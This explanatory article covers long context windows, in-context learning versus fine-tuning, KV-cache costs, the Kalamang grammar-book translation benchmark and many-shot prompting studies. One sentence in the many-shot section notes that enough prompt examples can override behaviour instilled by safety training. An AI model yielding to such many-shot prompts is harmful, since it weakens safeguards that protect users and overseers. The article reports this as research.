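# Long context windows as a substitute for retraining: learning from the prompt, specialised use and long-range planning

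## Context windows, weights and two ways to teach a model

A large language model is a program that predicts text. It reads and writes in tokens, pieces of text that may be a whole common word or a fragment of a rare one. Google's *Understand and count tokens* equates 100 tokens with 60 to 80 English words, and the usual rule of thumb is three quarters of a word per token. To produce an answer, the model predicts a token, appends it to the text so far, and predicts the next from the longer text. Each prediction depends on the model's weights and on the text in its context window.

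A model's weights are the numbers that training sets, and a large model has billions of them. Training runs the model over an enormous body of text and repeatedly shifts the weights slightly to make the correct next tokens more probable. Once training ends, the weights stay fixed. Facts that the model can produce without help from the prompt, such as the capital of Peru, come from the weights. Anthropic's guide *How context affects Claude's performance and cost* calls this parametric memory.

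The context window is the most tokens a model can take into account at once, counting both input and output. Instructions, attached documents, the conversation so far, tool results and the answer in progress all share it. Anthropic's *Context windows* compares it to working memory. The comparison is fair in at least one respect, because the contents do not last and a new session begins with the same weights and an empty window.

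Attention connects the tokens in the window. At every layer, the model computes three short lists of numbers for each token: a query, a key and a value. It multiplies the query of the current token with the key of each token up to that point, which gives a score for how well the two match. It then converts the scores into proportions that add up to one and averages the values in those proportions. The result for token i is the sum, over all tokens j up to i, of a(i,j) · v(j), where a(i,j) is proportional to exp(q(i) · k(j) / √d) and d is the number of entries in a key. In the message "my card has gone, please block it", if the query of "it" matches the key of "card" well, information about the card enters the model's processing of "it". Large models do this in dozens of layers, and each layer has several heads, which are parallel copies of the procedure with their own weights.

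A model's weights determine how it computes queries, keys and values from the text in its context window. New text can therefore change what the model does without changing any weights, which makes it possible to teach a model through a prompt.

### One task, taught both ways

Suppose a bank wants to sort customer messages into fifty categories, such as lost card, disputed payment and forgotten PIN, and its staff have labelled 2,000 old messages. A general model's weights contain plenty of information about lost cards, but none about this bank's habit of filing "the machine ate my card" under branch equipment.

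Fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on data for a task, puts that habit into the weights. The bank's engineers run the model over the labelled messages. For each one, the training program takes the probability p that the model gave to the correct category and computes a loss of −log p, which is close to zero for a confident right answer and very large for a confident wrong one. It then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss. The engineers usually go through the whole set several times and end up with a changed copy of the model. The change persists through every later session, so nobody needs to show the model the examples again, and the bank has paid nearly all of the cost before the first real message comes in.

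In-context learning does not change the model's weights. The bank pastes its labelled messages into the prompt, adds the new message at the end and asks for a category. Attention compares the new message with the examples, and the labels on similar examples become more likely predictions. Researchers call this many-shot prompting when the prompt contains hundreds or thousands of examples. The examples persist only in a file on the bank's own disk, so the bank has to include them in every session and pay for them each time.

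When the bank splits one category into two, an employee can update examples in the prompt by editing some labels, and the new scheme applies from the next message. If the examples are in the weights, engineers have to train the model again and then test that this has not damaged anything else. Fine-tuning a commercial model also requires its maker's permission. OpenAI's specification page *GPT-6 Astra*, which covers the predecessor of the company's current GPT-6.2 Astra, lists fine-tuning as not supported, so people outside OpenAI can teach that model only through its input.

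Three techniques reduce how much text the window must hold at once. Retrieval searches a store of documents and puts only the passages that seem relevant into the prompt. Compaction replaces a long history with a shorter summary so that work can continue. A notes file is text that an agent (a model that acts in a loop, calling tools and reading the results) writes outside its window and reads back later.

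These methods all leave information out, and they can leave out the wrong information. Subquadratic's *Introducing SubQ Savant, an Ultra-Long Context Reasoning Model* (2026) argues that retrieval and summaries risk discarding information before it is clear whether the task will need it. Subquadratic is a startup that sells very long windows, so it has a commercial interest in this argument, but Anthropic also accepts that compaction may drop details. However, Anthropic warns that accuracy and recall fall as a window fills, so the usable length is often shorter than the advertised one, and a short, well-chosen prompt can work better than a full one.

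### The KV cache and the price of length

A long prompt takes up memory in the ordinary hardware sense too. To generate a token, the model needs the keys and values of all the earlier tokens, and computing them afresh for every new token would be absurdly wasteful. The software that runs the model therefore stores them. This store is the KV cache, and its size in bytes per token is:

2 × layers × key-value heads × head dimension × bytes per number

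The 2 is there because each token has both a key and a value. Take a model with 80 layers, 8 key-value heads, a head dimension of 128 and 2-byte numbers, which is the shape of Meta's Llama 3 with 70 billion weights:

2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 327,680 bytes, or about 0.33 MB per token

If the bank's messages run to 40 tokens each with their labels, its 2,000 examples make a prompt of 80,000 tokens and a cache of 26 GB. A million tokens need 328 GB. That is more than twice the 140 GB that the weights themselves occupy at two bytes each, and more than four of Nvidia's H100 chips can hold at 80 GB apiece. Worse, everybody who uses the model can share one copy of the weights, while each user's private history needs a cache of its own. (It would be eight times as bad if the designers had not let eight query heads share each set of keys and values.)

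In a statement quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2024), the startup Magic AI estimated that a 100-million-token cache for Llama 3.1 405B, a much larger Meta model, would fill 638 H100s for a single user. That is 0.51 MB per token, close to the 0.52 MB the formula gives for this model, which has 126 layers compared with 80 in the example above.

Computation grows faster than memory as the prompt gets longer. In full (or dense) attention, each token's query is compared with the key of every earlier token, so a prompt of n tokens requires about n²/2 comparisons per head in each layer, and doubling its length quadruples the work. The bank's 80,000 tokens take 3.2 billion comparisons, and a million tokens take 500 billion. This hardly matters for short prompts, because the rest of the network does far more computation than attention does. But that other computation grows only linearly with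 length, and in a model of the shape above, attention overtakes it at around 100,000 tokens, by a rough estimate. Once the model has read the prompt, generating each new token requires a pass over the whole cache, so long contexts also slow generation.

Prompt caching saves users from paying twice for the model to process the same text. The provider keeps the KV cache after a request ends, and if the next request begins with the same text, the model reuses the cache and processes only what follows. The match must be unbroken from the start of the prompt because a token's keys and values depend on everything before it, so changing the first line means recomputing the rest. According to Anthropic's *Prompt caching*, a stored prompt lasts five minutes by default, counted from the start of the latest request that used it, or an hour at a higher price. A cached prompt still takes up its full space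 in the context window.

Cached input costs far less than ordinary input. For Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic charges $8 per million tokens of ordinary input, $10 per million to write tokens to the five-minute cache, and $0.20 per million to read them back. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* lists similar prices of $8 per million tokens for ordinary input and $0.40 for cached input.

For the bank, sending 80,000 tokens of examples with each message costs $0.64 at Fable 5.2's full price and $0.016 from the cache. Over a million messages, the examples cost $640,000 at full price or $16,000 cached. A million messages a year is about two a minute, which is enough to keep a five-minute cache active most of the time. A model with the examples in its weights needs only the 40 tokens of each message, which cost about $320 per million messages at full price, plus the cost of the training run.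 But sorting mail doesn't require a frontier model. On Claude Haiku 5.5, the small model in the family, reading the cached examples a million times costs $800. Fine-tuning still costs less per message at high volume, but the saving may be less than an engineer's pay for a week.

Agents depend on caching even more, since their prompts grow as they work. Anthropic's *How Claude Code uses prompt caching* explains that without caching, the service would reprocess an agent's full history on every turn. An agent that adds 5,000 tokens on each of 100 turns finishes with a history of 500,000 tokens but sends about 25 million in total. At Fable 5.2's prices, that input costs around $200 without caching and $10 with it.

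### From 2,048 tokens to ten million

None of this was a practical question in 2020, when the window of OpenAI's GPT-3 could hold about one labelled message for each of the bank's fifty categories. The table shows how context windows have grown since then. The sizes up to Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro come from the essay *The Context Window*, and the last column gives the number of the bank's 40-token examples that fit in each window.

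| Model | Date | Window in tokens | Labelled messages it holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 2,048 | 51 |
| GPT-3.5 | late 2022 | 4,096 | 102 |
| GPT-4 | early 2023 | 8,192 | 204 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | late 2023 | 128,000 | 3,200 |
| Claude 3 | early 2024 | 200,000 | 5,000 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 2024 | 1,000,000 | 25,000 |
| SubQ Savant | December 2026 | 4,000,000 | 100,000 |
| Fern 0.1 | late 2026 | 10,000,000 | 250,000 |

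Context windows grew nearly five-hundredfold in four years, but the leading models then stayed at a million tokens for a long period between Gemini 1.5 Pro and SubQ Savant, while other makers caught up with Google. Anthropic raised Claude Sonnet 4 to a million tokens in August 2025, as PYMNTS's *Anthropic Unveils 5X Expansion for Claude's Prompt Window* reported, and charged double for input on prompts above 200,000 tokens. A million was the common size by early 2026, and *The million token models* reports that five frontier models reached it in a single quarter. Willison noted that in March Anthropic dropped the surcharge for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

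A million tokens is still the common size for a context window. Fable 5.2 has a window that size, and so does the smaller Haiku 5.5. GPT-6 Astra has 1,050,000 tokens, of which at most 922,000 can be input, and OpenAI doubles the input price of the whole request once a prompt passes 272,000. Google's *Long context* gives a million or more for many Gemini models, and the website AI Toolbox lists Gemini 4 Carbon at 1,048,576. The Chinese company MiniMax chose a million again for M4, its new flagship, according to TechNode's *MiniMax launches M4 flagship model with million-token context and domestic chip support* (2026). These numbers are a little less comparable than they look, because makers split text into tokens differently. AI Toolbox, citing Anthropic, gives about 0.555 words per token for recent Claude models, so their million tokens hold about 555,000 words rather than the 750,000 the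 usual rule would predict.

Companies have offered much longer windows for years without displacing this standard. Magic announced a model with a 100-million-token window in 2024. Meta gave Llama 4 Scout a window of 10 million, though *The million token models* cites independent tests in which its recall weakened beyond one million. SiliconANGLE's *Refiant goes where rivals only promised with a 10 million-token AI model* (2026) covered Protea, another model of that length, in July, and Mirendil's Fern 0.1 matched it late in the year. Subquadratic advertised 12 million tokens in May, with 50 million to follow, according to a report that SoylentNews reposted, but Savant, the model it introduced in December, has 4 million.

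Subquadratic has published an account of how Savant avoids quadratic growth in attention computation. Sparse attention computes only some of the comparisons between tokens, on the assumption that most of them contribute almost nothing. The hard part is finding the ones that matter. The Chinese company DeepSeek uses a lightweight indexer for this in its own sparse attention, but the indexer scores every query against every key, so the selection step is itself quadratic. Subquadratic's method selects positions according to their content, and the company reports that the computation for both selection and attention grows in proportion to length. At 4 million tokens, it reports 575 times less attention computation per layer than dense attention would need. Its timings are consistent with linear growth. The first token of an answer arrives after 10.28 seconds for 1 million tokens of input and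 after 45 seconds for 4 million, a little over four times as long. Purely quadratic growth would make it sixteen times as long.

A window of a million tokens can hold the bank's labelled messages more than ten times over, and caching has made the price tolerable. It is less clear whether loading them counts as teaching, partly because examples in a prompt might give a model a new skill or might only point it to one that training had already put in the weights. If a bank or a hospital can give its documents to a general model, it has less reason to train a separate specialist, although researchers dispute whether a window can replace what an employee learns on the job. An agent with a distant goal has to follow a coherent plan over thousands of steps, choosing each action in light of the goal, the work already done and the reasons for it. A longer window has room for that record, but lack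 of room may not be what limits such agents.

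## Translating Kalamang from one grammar book

It is hard to tell whether a prompt has given a model a new skill, because the training data of a large model includes something on almost every subject. Kalamang is a rare exception. About 130 people speak it, on the Karas Islands off the coast of Indonesian New Guinea, and there is almost no text in it online. It also has no close relative with many speakers, so a model can't translate it well by treating it as a dialect of a bigger language. But the linguist Eline Visser published a thorough, 573-page grammar of it in 2022. If a model translates Kalamang badly without this book and well with it, most of the improvement must come from the prompt.

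Garrett Tanzer, Visser and three colleagues built a benchmark on this idea in *A Benchmark for Learning to Translate a New Language from One Grammar Book* (2023). With the Kalamang community's permission, they supplied the grammar, a bilingual word list and about 400 pairs of translated sentences. A model has to translate 50 sentences from English into Kalamang and 50 the other way. The whole book takes more than 200,000 tokens, which was too long for nearly every model of the time, so the benchmark also includes a medium-length version of about 50,000 tokens. *SIEVE* (2026) used the medium-length version.

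Tanzer served as the human learner. According to *True Zero-shot MT*, a newsletter by the researcher Sebastian Ruder, he read the grammar for more than ten hours and then spent several weeks on the translations, with access to the sentence pairs and the internet. He did better than all the models in the original test, of which Anthropic's Claude 2 came closest.

### Gemini 1.5 against the human learner

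In February 2024 Google put the entire book and the word list into the million-token window of Gemini 1.5 Pro. Jeff Dean, Google DeepMind's chief scientist, reported the result in a statement quoted in *The One and a Half Gemini*. The model's translations were almost random without the materials, but with them it scored 58.3 from English into Kalamang, compared with 57.0 for the human learner and 45.8 for the best earlier model.

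These are chrF scores, which measure how much a translation's spelling overlaps with that of a reference translation. The program cuts both texts into runs of one to six characters. Precision, P, is the share of the translation's runs that also occur in the reference, and recall, R, is the share of the reference's runs that also occur in the translation. The score is:

100 × 5PR / (4P + R)

This gives recall more weight than precision. A translation with a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 0.6 scores 57.7, about the same as Gemini and Tanzer.

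Pichai and Hassabis, in *Our next-generation model*, wrote that Gemini learned to translate into Kalamang about as well as a person learning from the same materials. Slator's *Google AI Chief Touts Ultra Low Resource Machine Translation* quoted a sceptic who asked whether any of the 200 or so people able to judge the translations had done so. Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language*, note that the human ratings came from the human learner in that comparison, who was not fluent and was also rating his own work.

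Those ratings were less favourable to Gemini than the automatic scores. Computer Weekly's *Google claims AI advances with Gemini LLM* reports that, for translation into English, the model scored 4.36 out of 6 and the learner 5.52. This doesn't contradict the near tie in translation into Kalamang, but it makes "human level" too broad a description. That near tie is also based on just 50 short, easy sentences. Aycock and colleagues cite research in which systems had to differ by about 3 chrF points before nine in ten people agreed on which was better, and Gemini led by 1.3. Gemini's gain of more than 12 points over earlier models is much harder to dismiss.

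### Explanations and example sentences

Visser's grammar explains, for instance, that the ending *-at* attaches to the last word of a sentence's object. It also prints over a thousand example sentences, such as *Bal se sorat koraru*, "The dog has bitten the fish", usually with a gloss that gives the meaning or function of each part. Google's test could not show whether the model was using the explanations, the examples or both.

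Aycock and colleagues separated the examples from the explanations by hand and gave each to Gemini 1.5 Flash, a cheaper model than Pro. They pooled the test sentences into one set of 100 and scored the translations with chrF++, which also counts matching words and word pairs, so their scores can't be compared with those above. The lengths in the table are in words and punctuation marks.

| Material | Length | Into Kalamang | Into English |
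|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| Whole book | 99,600 | 34.4 | 34.4 |
| Explanations only | 81,300 | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| Examples only, as printed | 18,300 | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| Examples, reformatted with glosses | 22,700 | 33.7 | 32.8 |
| Examples, reformatted without glosses | 15,600 | 26.6 | 33.1 |
| Word list only | 9,000 | 29.1 | 27.9 |
| Examples retrieved for each word | 800 | 38.9 | 33.4 |

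The explanations make up about four fifths of the book but add very little to the examples. The examples alone scored slightly higher than the whole book for translation into English, while the whole book scored 0.7 points higher than the glossed examples for translation into Kalamang. The explanations helped when the model had nothing else, but a word list a ninth as long helped more. An even shorter prompt, with a few sentences chosen because they resembled words in the text to be translated, scored 4.5 points higher than the entire book for translation into Kalamang.

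The same pattern appeared in two better-documented languages. For Guarani, Gemini translated worse with the whole grammar book than with no book (scoring 22.2 against 26.6 when translating from English), while with the examples alone it did about as well as with no book. Nepali scores barely changed.

Aycock and colleagues argue that scores depend on vocabulary. Across all their prompts, the share of the test's distinct words that appeared in the prompt accounted for 84% of the variation in scores for translation into Kalamang and 87% for translation into English. They conclude that the explanations help only by mentioning more words. Their numbers don't fully support this. The whole book, the examples without glosses and the retrieved examples all cover about 46% of the Kalamang words in the test, yet they score 34.4, 26.6 and 38.9 respectively. Layout and selection clearly matter too, and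 differences of that size could mask a small benefit from the explanations. Still, if the model were learning much from 81,000 words of grammar, the effect should be easier to find.

They also fine-tuned NLLB, an open translation model with 1.3 billion weights, on the book's example sentences, which took about an hour on a single GPU. It scored 34.2 into Kalamang, level with Gemini Flash with the whole book in its prompt and well above Gemini with the same sentences in its prompt (26.6). Into English, NLLB scored 28.6, against 33.1 for Gemini with those sentences. Adding 400 more sentence pairs raised NLLB's scores to 38.7 into Kalamang and 36.9 into English.

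NLLB was built for translation, so this is not a clean comparison of prompting with fine-tuning. When Aycock and colleagues fine-tuned Gemini Flash on the sentences, it scored only 20.2 into Kalamang and 19.3 into English, much worse than when it had them in the prompt. Meta's small Llama 3.1 8B did better into Kalamang when fine-tuned, scoring 18.5 compared with 7.3 when prompted. A community with a thousand translated sentences and no budget would probably do best with NLLB, but the result does not establish that fine-tuning on examples is generally better than putting them in the prompt.

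Translation may be the wrong test of a grammar book, so Aycock and colleagues tried two tasks where grammar should matter more. The model had to tell real Kalamang sentences from copies with the words in the wrong order, and to gloss sentences by labelling the parts of each word. The book's explanations did not help with these tasks either. In glossing, the model labelled 45.4% of word parts correctly with the examples, 40.1% with the whole book and 21.0% with the explanations alone.

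A list of standard grammatical features from a database of the world's languages, such as whether Kalamang has definite articles, did help. Together with the examples, it raised accuracy on the word-order task by up to 3 points and on glossing to 46.1%. The gain on glossing is tiny for a test of 97 sentences. This is fairly weak evidence that models can use grammar in this form, though there is strong evidence that Gemini Flash could not use Visser's prose. She wrote for linguists, and a textbook for learners might have worked better.

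Gemini Flash seems to have translated more by finding similar sentences and adapting them than by applying rules to sentences unlike any example, as a person studying a textbook would. This is still useful in-context learning, but it means that a manual can be a poor substitute for worked examples even when the manual fits easily in the context window.

### Can newer models follow the rules?

Gemini 1.5 Flash is a small model from 2024. Petty, Goe and Linzen (2026), in *Evaluating In-Context Translation with Synchronous Context-Free Grammar Transduction*, tested GPT-5 and several smaller models on invented languages, with a grammar in the prompt and no example sentences. Each rule in such a grammar describes both languages at once. For English and Japanese, a rule might be:

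VP → ⟨VB NP, NP VB⟩

Under this rule, the verb comes before its object in the first language and after it in the second. Other rules pair individual words. A program generates the vocabulary and the sentences, so the languages cannot have been in any training data, and every sentence comes with a correct translation. A model's answer counts only if it matches that translation exactly.

GPT-5 translated almost perfectly with the smallest grammars and shortest sentences. It could only have done this by applying the rules, and Petty and colleagues present the result as evidence against the view that models can't use a description of a language. But accuracy fell sharply as grammars grew from hundreds of rules toward the several thousand that a human language would need, and noticeably for sentences of more than 20 words. Changing the word order made almost no difference. Less common scripts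 and verb endings were harder, especially verb endings that only the target language had. The model's typical mistakes were picking the wrong word from the vocabulary, inventing one or leaving a word untranslated.

So GPT-5 could reorder a sentence by rule, and its trouble was mostly in finding the right words in a long list. Kalamang's dictionary has over 3,000 entries, so a complete description of the language would fall in the range where accuracy had already dropped. Formal rules are also much easier to apply than a linguist's prose, because they leave nothing to interpret. The results of Petty and colleagues and of Aycock and colleagues are therefore compatible.

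A model can also get better at using such material through training on other languages. In *Reinforcement Learning Elicits Contextual Learning of Unseen Language Translation*, Šnajdr, Vamvas and colleagues (2026) gave a small model, Qwen3-4B, short prompts with dictionary entries, up to five example sentences and, where available, two passages from a grammar book. The model produced several translations of each sentence, and reinforcement learning made the ones with higher chrF scores more likely. None of the training data was in Kalamang.

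Reinforcement learning raised the model's score for translating into Kalamang from 25.6 to 34.6, while ordinary fine-tuning on correct translations reached only 28.6. Averaged over Kalamang and four other languages absent from the training, reinforcement learning raised the score from 18 to 27, while ordinary fine-tuning lowered it to 9. Ordinary fine-tuning scored higher on the languages in the training data. It put those languages into the weights, but apparently weakened the model's ability to use a prompt about any other language.

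Šnajdr and colleagues also repeated the training with parts of the prompt missing. For translation into Kalamang, the score fell by 8.4 points without the dictionary, 7.3 without the example sentences and 1.5 without the grammar passages. For translation from Kalamang, it fell by 0.2 without the grammar passages. Even a model trained to use all three gained little from the grammar, though two raw excerpts are a much weaker test of it than a whole book.

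Vocabulary also mattered in *ConlangBench* (Jeong, Yi and colleagues, 2026), which covered 21 constructed languages, from Esperanto to Klingon. People write in these languages online, so models have already seen them, but some of the languages have words that resemble nothing in a natural language. Dictionary entries in the prompt helped more where the model's training was less useful. When the prompt supplied the closest entry for each word, Qwen3.5-9B gained 9.8 chrF++ points on languages with wholly invented vocabularies and 5.1 on languages that borrow their words.

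### When more text stops helping

None of these tests filled a million-token window. Salim, Carlin and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Many-Shot Translation*, did so for Javanese and Sundanese, two Indonesian languages with tens of millions of speakers but relatively little good training data. They doubled the material in the prompt step by step from 128 tokens to about a million and tested two open models with windows of that size, Qwen2.5-7B and Nemotron-8B. The material was of three kinds:

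- ordinary web text in the target language
- instructions and answers in the target language, which other researchers had machine-translated from English
- sentence pairs, with either English or Indonesian as the other language

The best prompts improved chrF++ by only about 4 points on average. Salim and colleagues report that gains level off at roughly 16,000 to 65,000 tokens, but their detailed scores show that the models differed more than this range suggests. Qwen did best with 131,000 or 262,000 tokens in 13 of 16 comparisons, whereas Nemotron never did best with more than 65,000, and with plain web text it peaked at 2,000 or fewer. Both models got worse when the prompt filled more than half the context window. Qwen then sometimes scored lower than it did with no material at all, and its answers became abnormally long.

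These are small models, and larger ones may cope better with longer prompts. The kind of text mattered at least as much as the amount. Sentence pairs helped most and web text least, as one would expect. Instructions and answers were surprisingly useful, given that they contain no translations. They raised Nemotron's Javanese-to-English score from 48.6 to 51.7, matching its best score with English sentence pairs. Most likely, Nemotron had already learned a good deal of Javanese in training, and the prompt mostly helped it use that knowledge. This explanation is much less plausible for Kalamang.

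## Thousands of examples in the prompt against fine-tuning on the same examples

Most tasks require a model to learn less from the prompt than translating Kalamang does. Given a bank's 2,000 labelled messages, a general model only has to learn where that bank sets the boundaries between its categories. Once context windows could hold that many examples, two research groups tested whether filling them could replace fine-tuning. A group at Google DeepMind used a large model, and a group mostly from Carnegie Mellon and Tel Aviv universities used small ones. Those models are now old, but researchers still take their questions from the two studies.

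### Gemini with up to 8,192 examples

In *Many-Shot In-Context Learning* (2024), Agarwal, Singh and colleagues gave Gemini 1.5 Pro up to 8,192 examples of a task in a single prompt. On all eleven tasks in their main comparison, including planning problems, the best long prompt beat a short one of 1 to 32 examples. The gains ranged from 5 points for summarising news to 36 for a puzzle with binary digits.

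They compared prompting with fine-tuning on translation from English into Bemba and Kurdish, using the same model and the same sentence pairs for both. These are chrF++ scores:

| Language | Sentence pairs | One pair in the prompt | All pairs in the prompt | Fine-tuned on all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bemba | 250 | 28.3 | 43.3 | 43.8 |
| Bemba | 997 | 28.3 | 47.2 | 47.7 |
| Kurdish | 250 | 39.5 | 42.7 | 43.8 |
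| Kurdish | 997 | 39.5 | 44.0 | 46.5 |

Prompting and fine-tuning scored about the same for Bemba. For Kurdish, fine-tuning with all 997 pairs scored 2.5 points higher than prompting, and scores varied by at most half a point between runs. Filling the Bemba prompt with repeats of the same 25 pairs hardly changed the score, so the improvement from adding pairs came from new information rather than the length of the prompt.

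Good examples for reasoning tasks take a lot of work to produce, because somebody has to write out each solution. Agarwal and colleagues tried two substitutes. In one, the model wrote several solutions to each problem and the researchers kept those with the correct final answer. On competition mathematics, the model scored about 5 points higher with these than with human-written solutions. In the other, the prompt held a long list of problems without solutions, plus a few worked examples to show the format. The model did as well with this prompt as with human-written solutions, or better. On eight puzzle tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, it scored 72.1% with three human-written solutions, 77.1% with the unsolved problems and 83% with its own solutions.

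A list of unsolved problems contains no information about how to solve them. When such a list helps, it probably does so by narrowing down which of the model's existing skills the task needs. Agarwal and colleagues also tried this with translation into Kurdish, listing English sentences without their translations, and it didn't help.

Other tests are harder to explain as the examples reminding the model of what it already knew. In one, the researchers rotated the labels on financial news, so that "negative" became "neutral", "neutral" became "positive" and "positive" became "negative". Accuracy was poor with a few examples, but with as many as 2,048 it was close to the level reached with the ordinary labels. Enough examples can also override behaviour instilled by safety training. In the binary puzzle, the model read a row of 20 digits and had to state, at each position, whether the number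 of ones so far was odd or even. Changing one digit reverses every later answer, so copying from the most similar example fails. Gemini kept improving up to 8,192 examples, or 540,000 tokens. It still got most of the rows wrong, but it outscored a small transformer trained from scratch on 20 times as many examples.

### Small models and 80,000 tokens

*In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models* (Bertsch, Ivgi and colleagues, 2025) covered more ways of using a set of examples. It tested open models with about 7 billion weights, mainly versions of Llama 2, on five classification datasets. The prompt held either random examples or examples retrieved for each test message by BM25, a retrieval program that favours examples sharing words with the message, especially rare ones. The table gives the best accuracy, in per cent, of the Llama 2 version with an 80,000-token window.

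| Dataset | Labels | Random examples | Retrieved examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| TREC (types of question) | 6 | 90.0 | 94.3 |
| TREC-fine (narrower types) | 50 | 77.2 | 83.9 |
| NLU (requests to an assistant) | 68 | 87.5 | 89.6 |
| Banking-77 (bank customers' queries) | 77 | 88.1 | 94.0 |
| Clinic-150 (requests in many domains) | 151 | 89.3 | 93.8 |

Going from 10 random examples to 1,000 raised this model's accuracy by 36.8 points on average. On a sixth dataset, where the task is to summarise chat conversations, quality kept improving until at least 250 examples, and retrieval made little difference.

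Retrieving examples for each message helped less as the prompt grew. On Banking-77, retrieval's lead over random selection fell from 51.5 points with one example to 4.9 with 1,500. This affects the price, because retrieval gives each message a different prompt, which prevents ordinary prompt caching.

Bertsch and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 both by changing all its weights and with LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights. When examples were fairly scarce, prompting generally beat LoRA. On Clinic-150, neither kind of fine-tuning beat prompting with the same number of examples, whatever that number was. But on most datasets, the highest score came from changing all the weights using far more examples than the context window could hold. Fine-tuning's advantage was therefore mostly that it could use more data. The experiment's design may also have put fine-tuning at a slight disadvantage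 on datasets with many labels, since the fine-tuned models had a new output layer that needed data for each label.

To test how the model uses so many examples, Bertsch and colleagues restricted attention so that each example connected only to a small block of neighbours and to the block at the start of the prompt, while the test message could still draw on everything. On Banking-77, blocks of 50 examples preserved 95% of the accuracy of full attention. The researchers conclude that the model answers mainly by finding similar examples, without first combining all the examples into a rule. This fits how Gemini Flash seemed to translate Kalamang, but not the binary puzzle. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that larger models may depend less on similar examples, though they leave the question open.

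### The failures with 174 labels

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) reached a much more pessimistic conclusion in *LongICLBench*, which tested 15 models on six datasets with 28 to 174 labels, using one to five examples per label. The hardest dataset, Discovery, asks which of 174 words or phrases best connects a pair of sentences. Gemini 1.5 Pro chose correctly 14% of the time with one example per label and 2.8% with five. GPT-4 Turbo never scored above 1.5%, and random guessing would score 0.6%. A model fine-tuned for the task reached 87.4%.

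Fine-tuning scored 87% against 14% for prompting, but the two methods were not compared on equal data. Discovery has at least 10,000 examples of each connecting phrase, so a fine-tuned model can learn from more than a million, while the longest prompt held 870. Discovery's labels are also less helpful than one like "lost or stolen card", which is nearly self-explanatory. Several connecting phrases could suit the same two sentences, and five examples of each give a model little evidence of which one the original writer chose.

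The two groups' results on Banking-77 largely agree. Li and colleagues raised the accuracy of a Llama 2 model with a 32,000-token window from 30.2% with one example per label to 77.2% with five. Bertsch and colleagues, also using a Llama 2 model with a 32,000-token window, got 82.4% when they filled the window with examples. They also point out that in the tasks where long prompts didn't help, accuracy was near zero from the start or was already falling between one and ten examples. In addition, their software restricted answers to valid labels, whereas the models in *LongICLBench* could write anything.

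Some of the failures were specific to particular models. As the Banking-77 prompt grew from one example per label to five, GPT-4 Turbo rose from 73.5% to 84.4%, while Claude 3 Opus fell from 60% to 26%. In 2024, a long prompt could clearly teach this task to some models, but not to every model whose context window could hold it.

### Choosing, ordering and stopping

In *Test-Time Adaptation via Many-Shot Prompting*, Upasani, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B, a newer small model, on the same 77 banking categories. They report that accuracy levelled off at 50 to 70 examples per category. With randomly chosen examples, accuracy was 80.8% at 50 per category (3,850 in all) and 82.3% at 70 (5,390). But 5,390 examples filled the model's window, and accuracy varied by 2 to 3% when the researchers shuffled the same examples, so it is hard to tell whether accuracy had levelled off or was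 still rising slowly when space ran out.

Choosing examples well worked about as well as adding thousands of random ones. With only the most similar example from each category, the model scored 83.4%, slightly more than with 5,390 random examples. When Upasani and colleagues kept adding similar examples, accuracy fell to 67.4% at 70 per category. They blame redundancy, since near-copies take up attention without adding information. Bertsch and colleagues saw no such drop, perhaps because they added random examples to their retrieved prompts whenever they ran out of ones that shared words with the message.

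How much examples help also depends on what the weights lack. Upasani and colleagues gave Llama 3.3 70B up to 32 examples of other tasks:

- On a task of extracting facts from documents, accuracy rose from 39.7% with no examples to 89.7% with 32.
- On a set of science questions, it jumped from 38.8% to 93.7% with four examples and then stopped rising. Four questions can't teach much science, so they probably showed the model how to present its answer.
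- Translation from English into German improved only from 34.5 to 37.5 on BLEU, a score for overlap with a reference translation.

The gain was large in Bemba but small in German. The model had already learned German well in training, so 32 sentence pairs could add little.

More examples can also make results worse. In *Many-Shot In-Context Learning*, Gemini's news summaries got worse beyond 50 examples, and some opened with an invented date and time. None of the example summaries contained dates, but archived news pages in the training data probably did. *AdapShot* (Ou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) found that the best number of examples differed between models and tasks. When Qwen2.5-7B had to judge whether a sentence answers a question, it was right 78% of the time with 256 examples and 66.7% with 1,024.

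AdapShot sets the number of examples separately for each query. It ranks the examples by relevance and uses the smallest set with which the model is confident enough to answer. It also stores each example's keys and values separately and adjusts their position information when it reorders the examples, so it can retrieve them without processing them again. On average it was 4.6 times as fast as an earlier method for long prompts and about 10% more accurate. But with a 3-billion-weight Llama on the same question-and-sentence task, it scored 51.2%, below the 57.9% from a fixed set of 512 examples.

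For classification, the order of the examples matters less in long prompts. Bertsch and colleagues found that shuffling 1,000 examples changed fewer than half as many answers as shuffling 10. But it is still best to avoid grouping the examples by label, which lowered the score of one of their Llama models by 25.7 points on Clinic-150 with 1,169 examples. In *LongICLBench*, the same grouping lowered GPT-4 Turbo's score by 20.3 points on a task about relations between people and organisations. An export from a bank's filing system might well be sorted this way.

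### Worked solutions behave differently

*Many-Shot CoT-ICL* (Chung, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether these patterns hold when each example includes its reasoning, using up to 128 worked solutions to maths problems and questions about detective stories. Classification showed the usual steady gains. On the reasoning tasks, models that answer directly became erratic and often got worse, and even the 70-billion-weight Llama 3.3 sometimes lost accuracy.

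Models trained to reason before they answer improved when given more examples. Qwen3-14B solved 66.2% of geometry problems with 16 worked solutions in the prompt and 73.1% with 128, while writing 24% less reasoning. With reasoning switched off, it solved 65.8% with the same 128 solutions.

Choosing examples similar to the question helped with bank queries but not with reasoning, where prompts made from the most similar questions did worse than prompts made from the least similar ones or from an unselected set. Two geometry problems can look alike but need different methods, so a worked solution to one can suggest the wrong method for the other. On reasoning tasks, accuracy also varied more between orderings of the examples as their number grew, the reverse of what Bertsch and colleagues had found.

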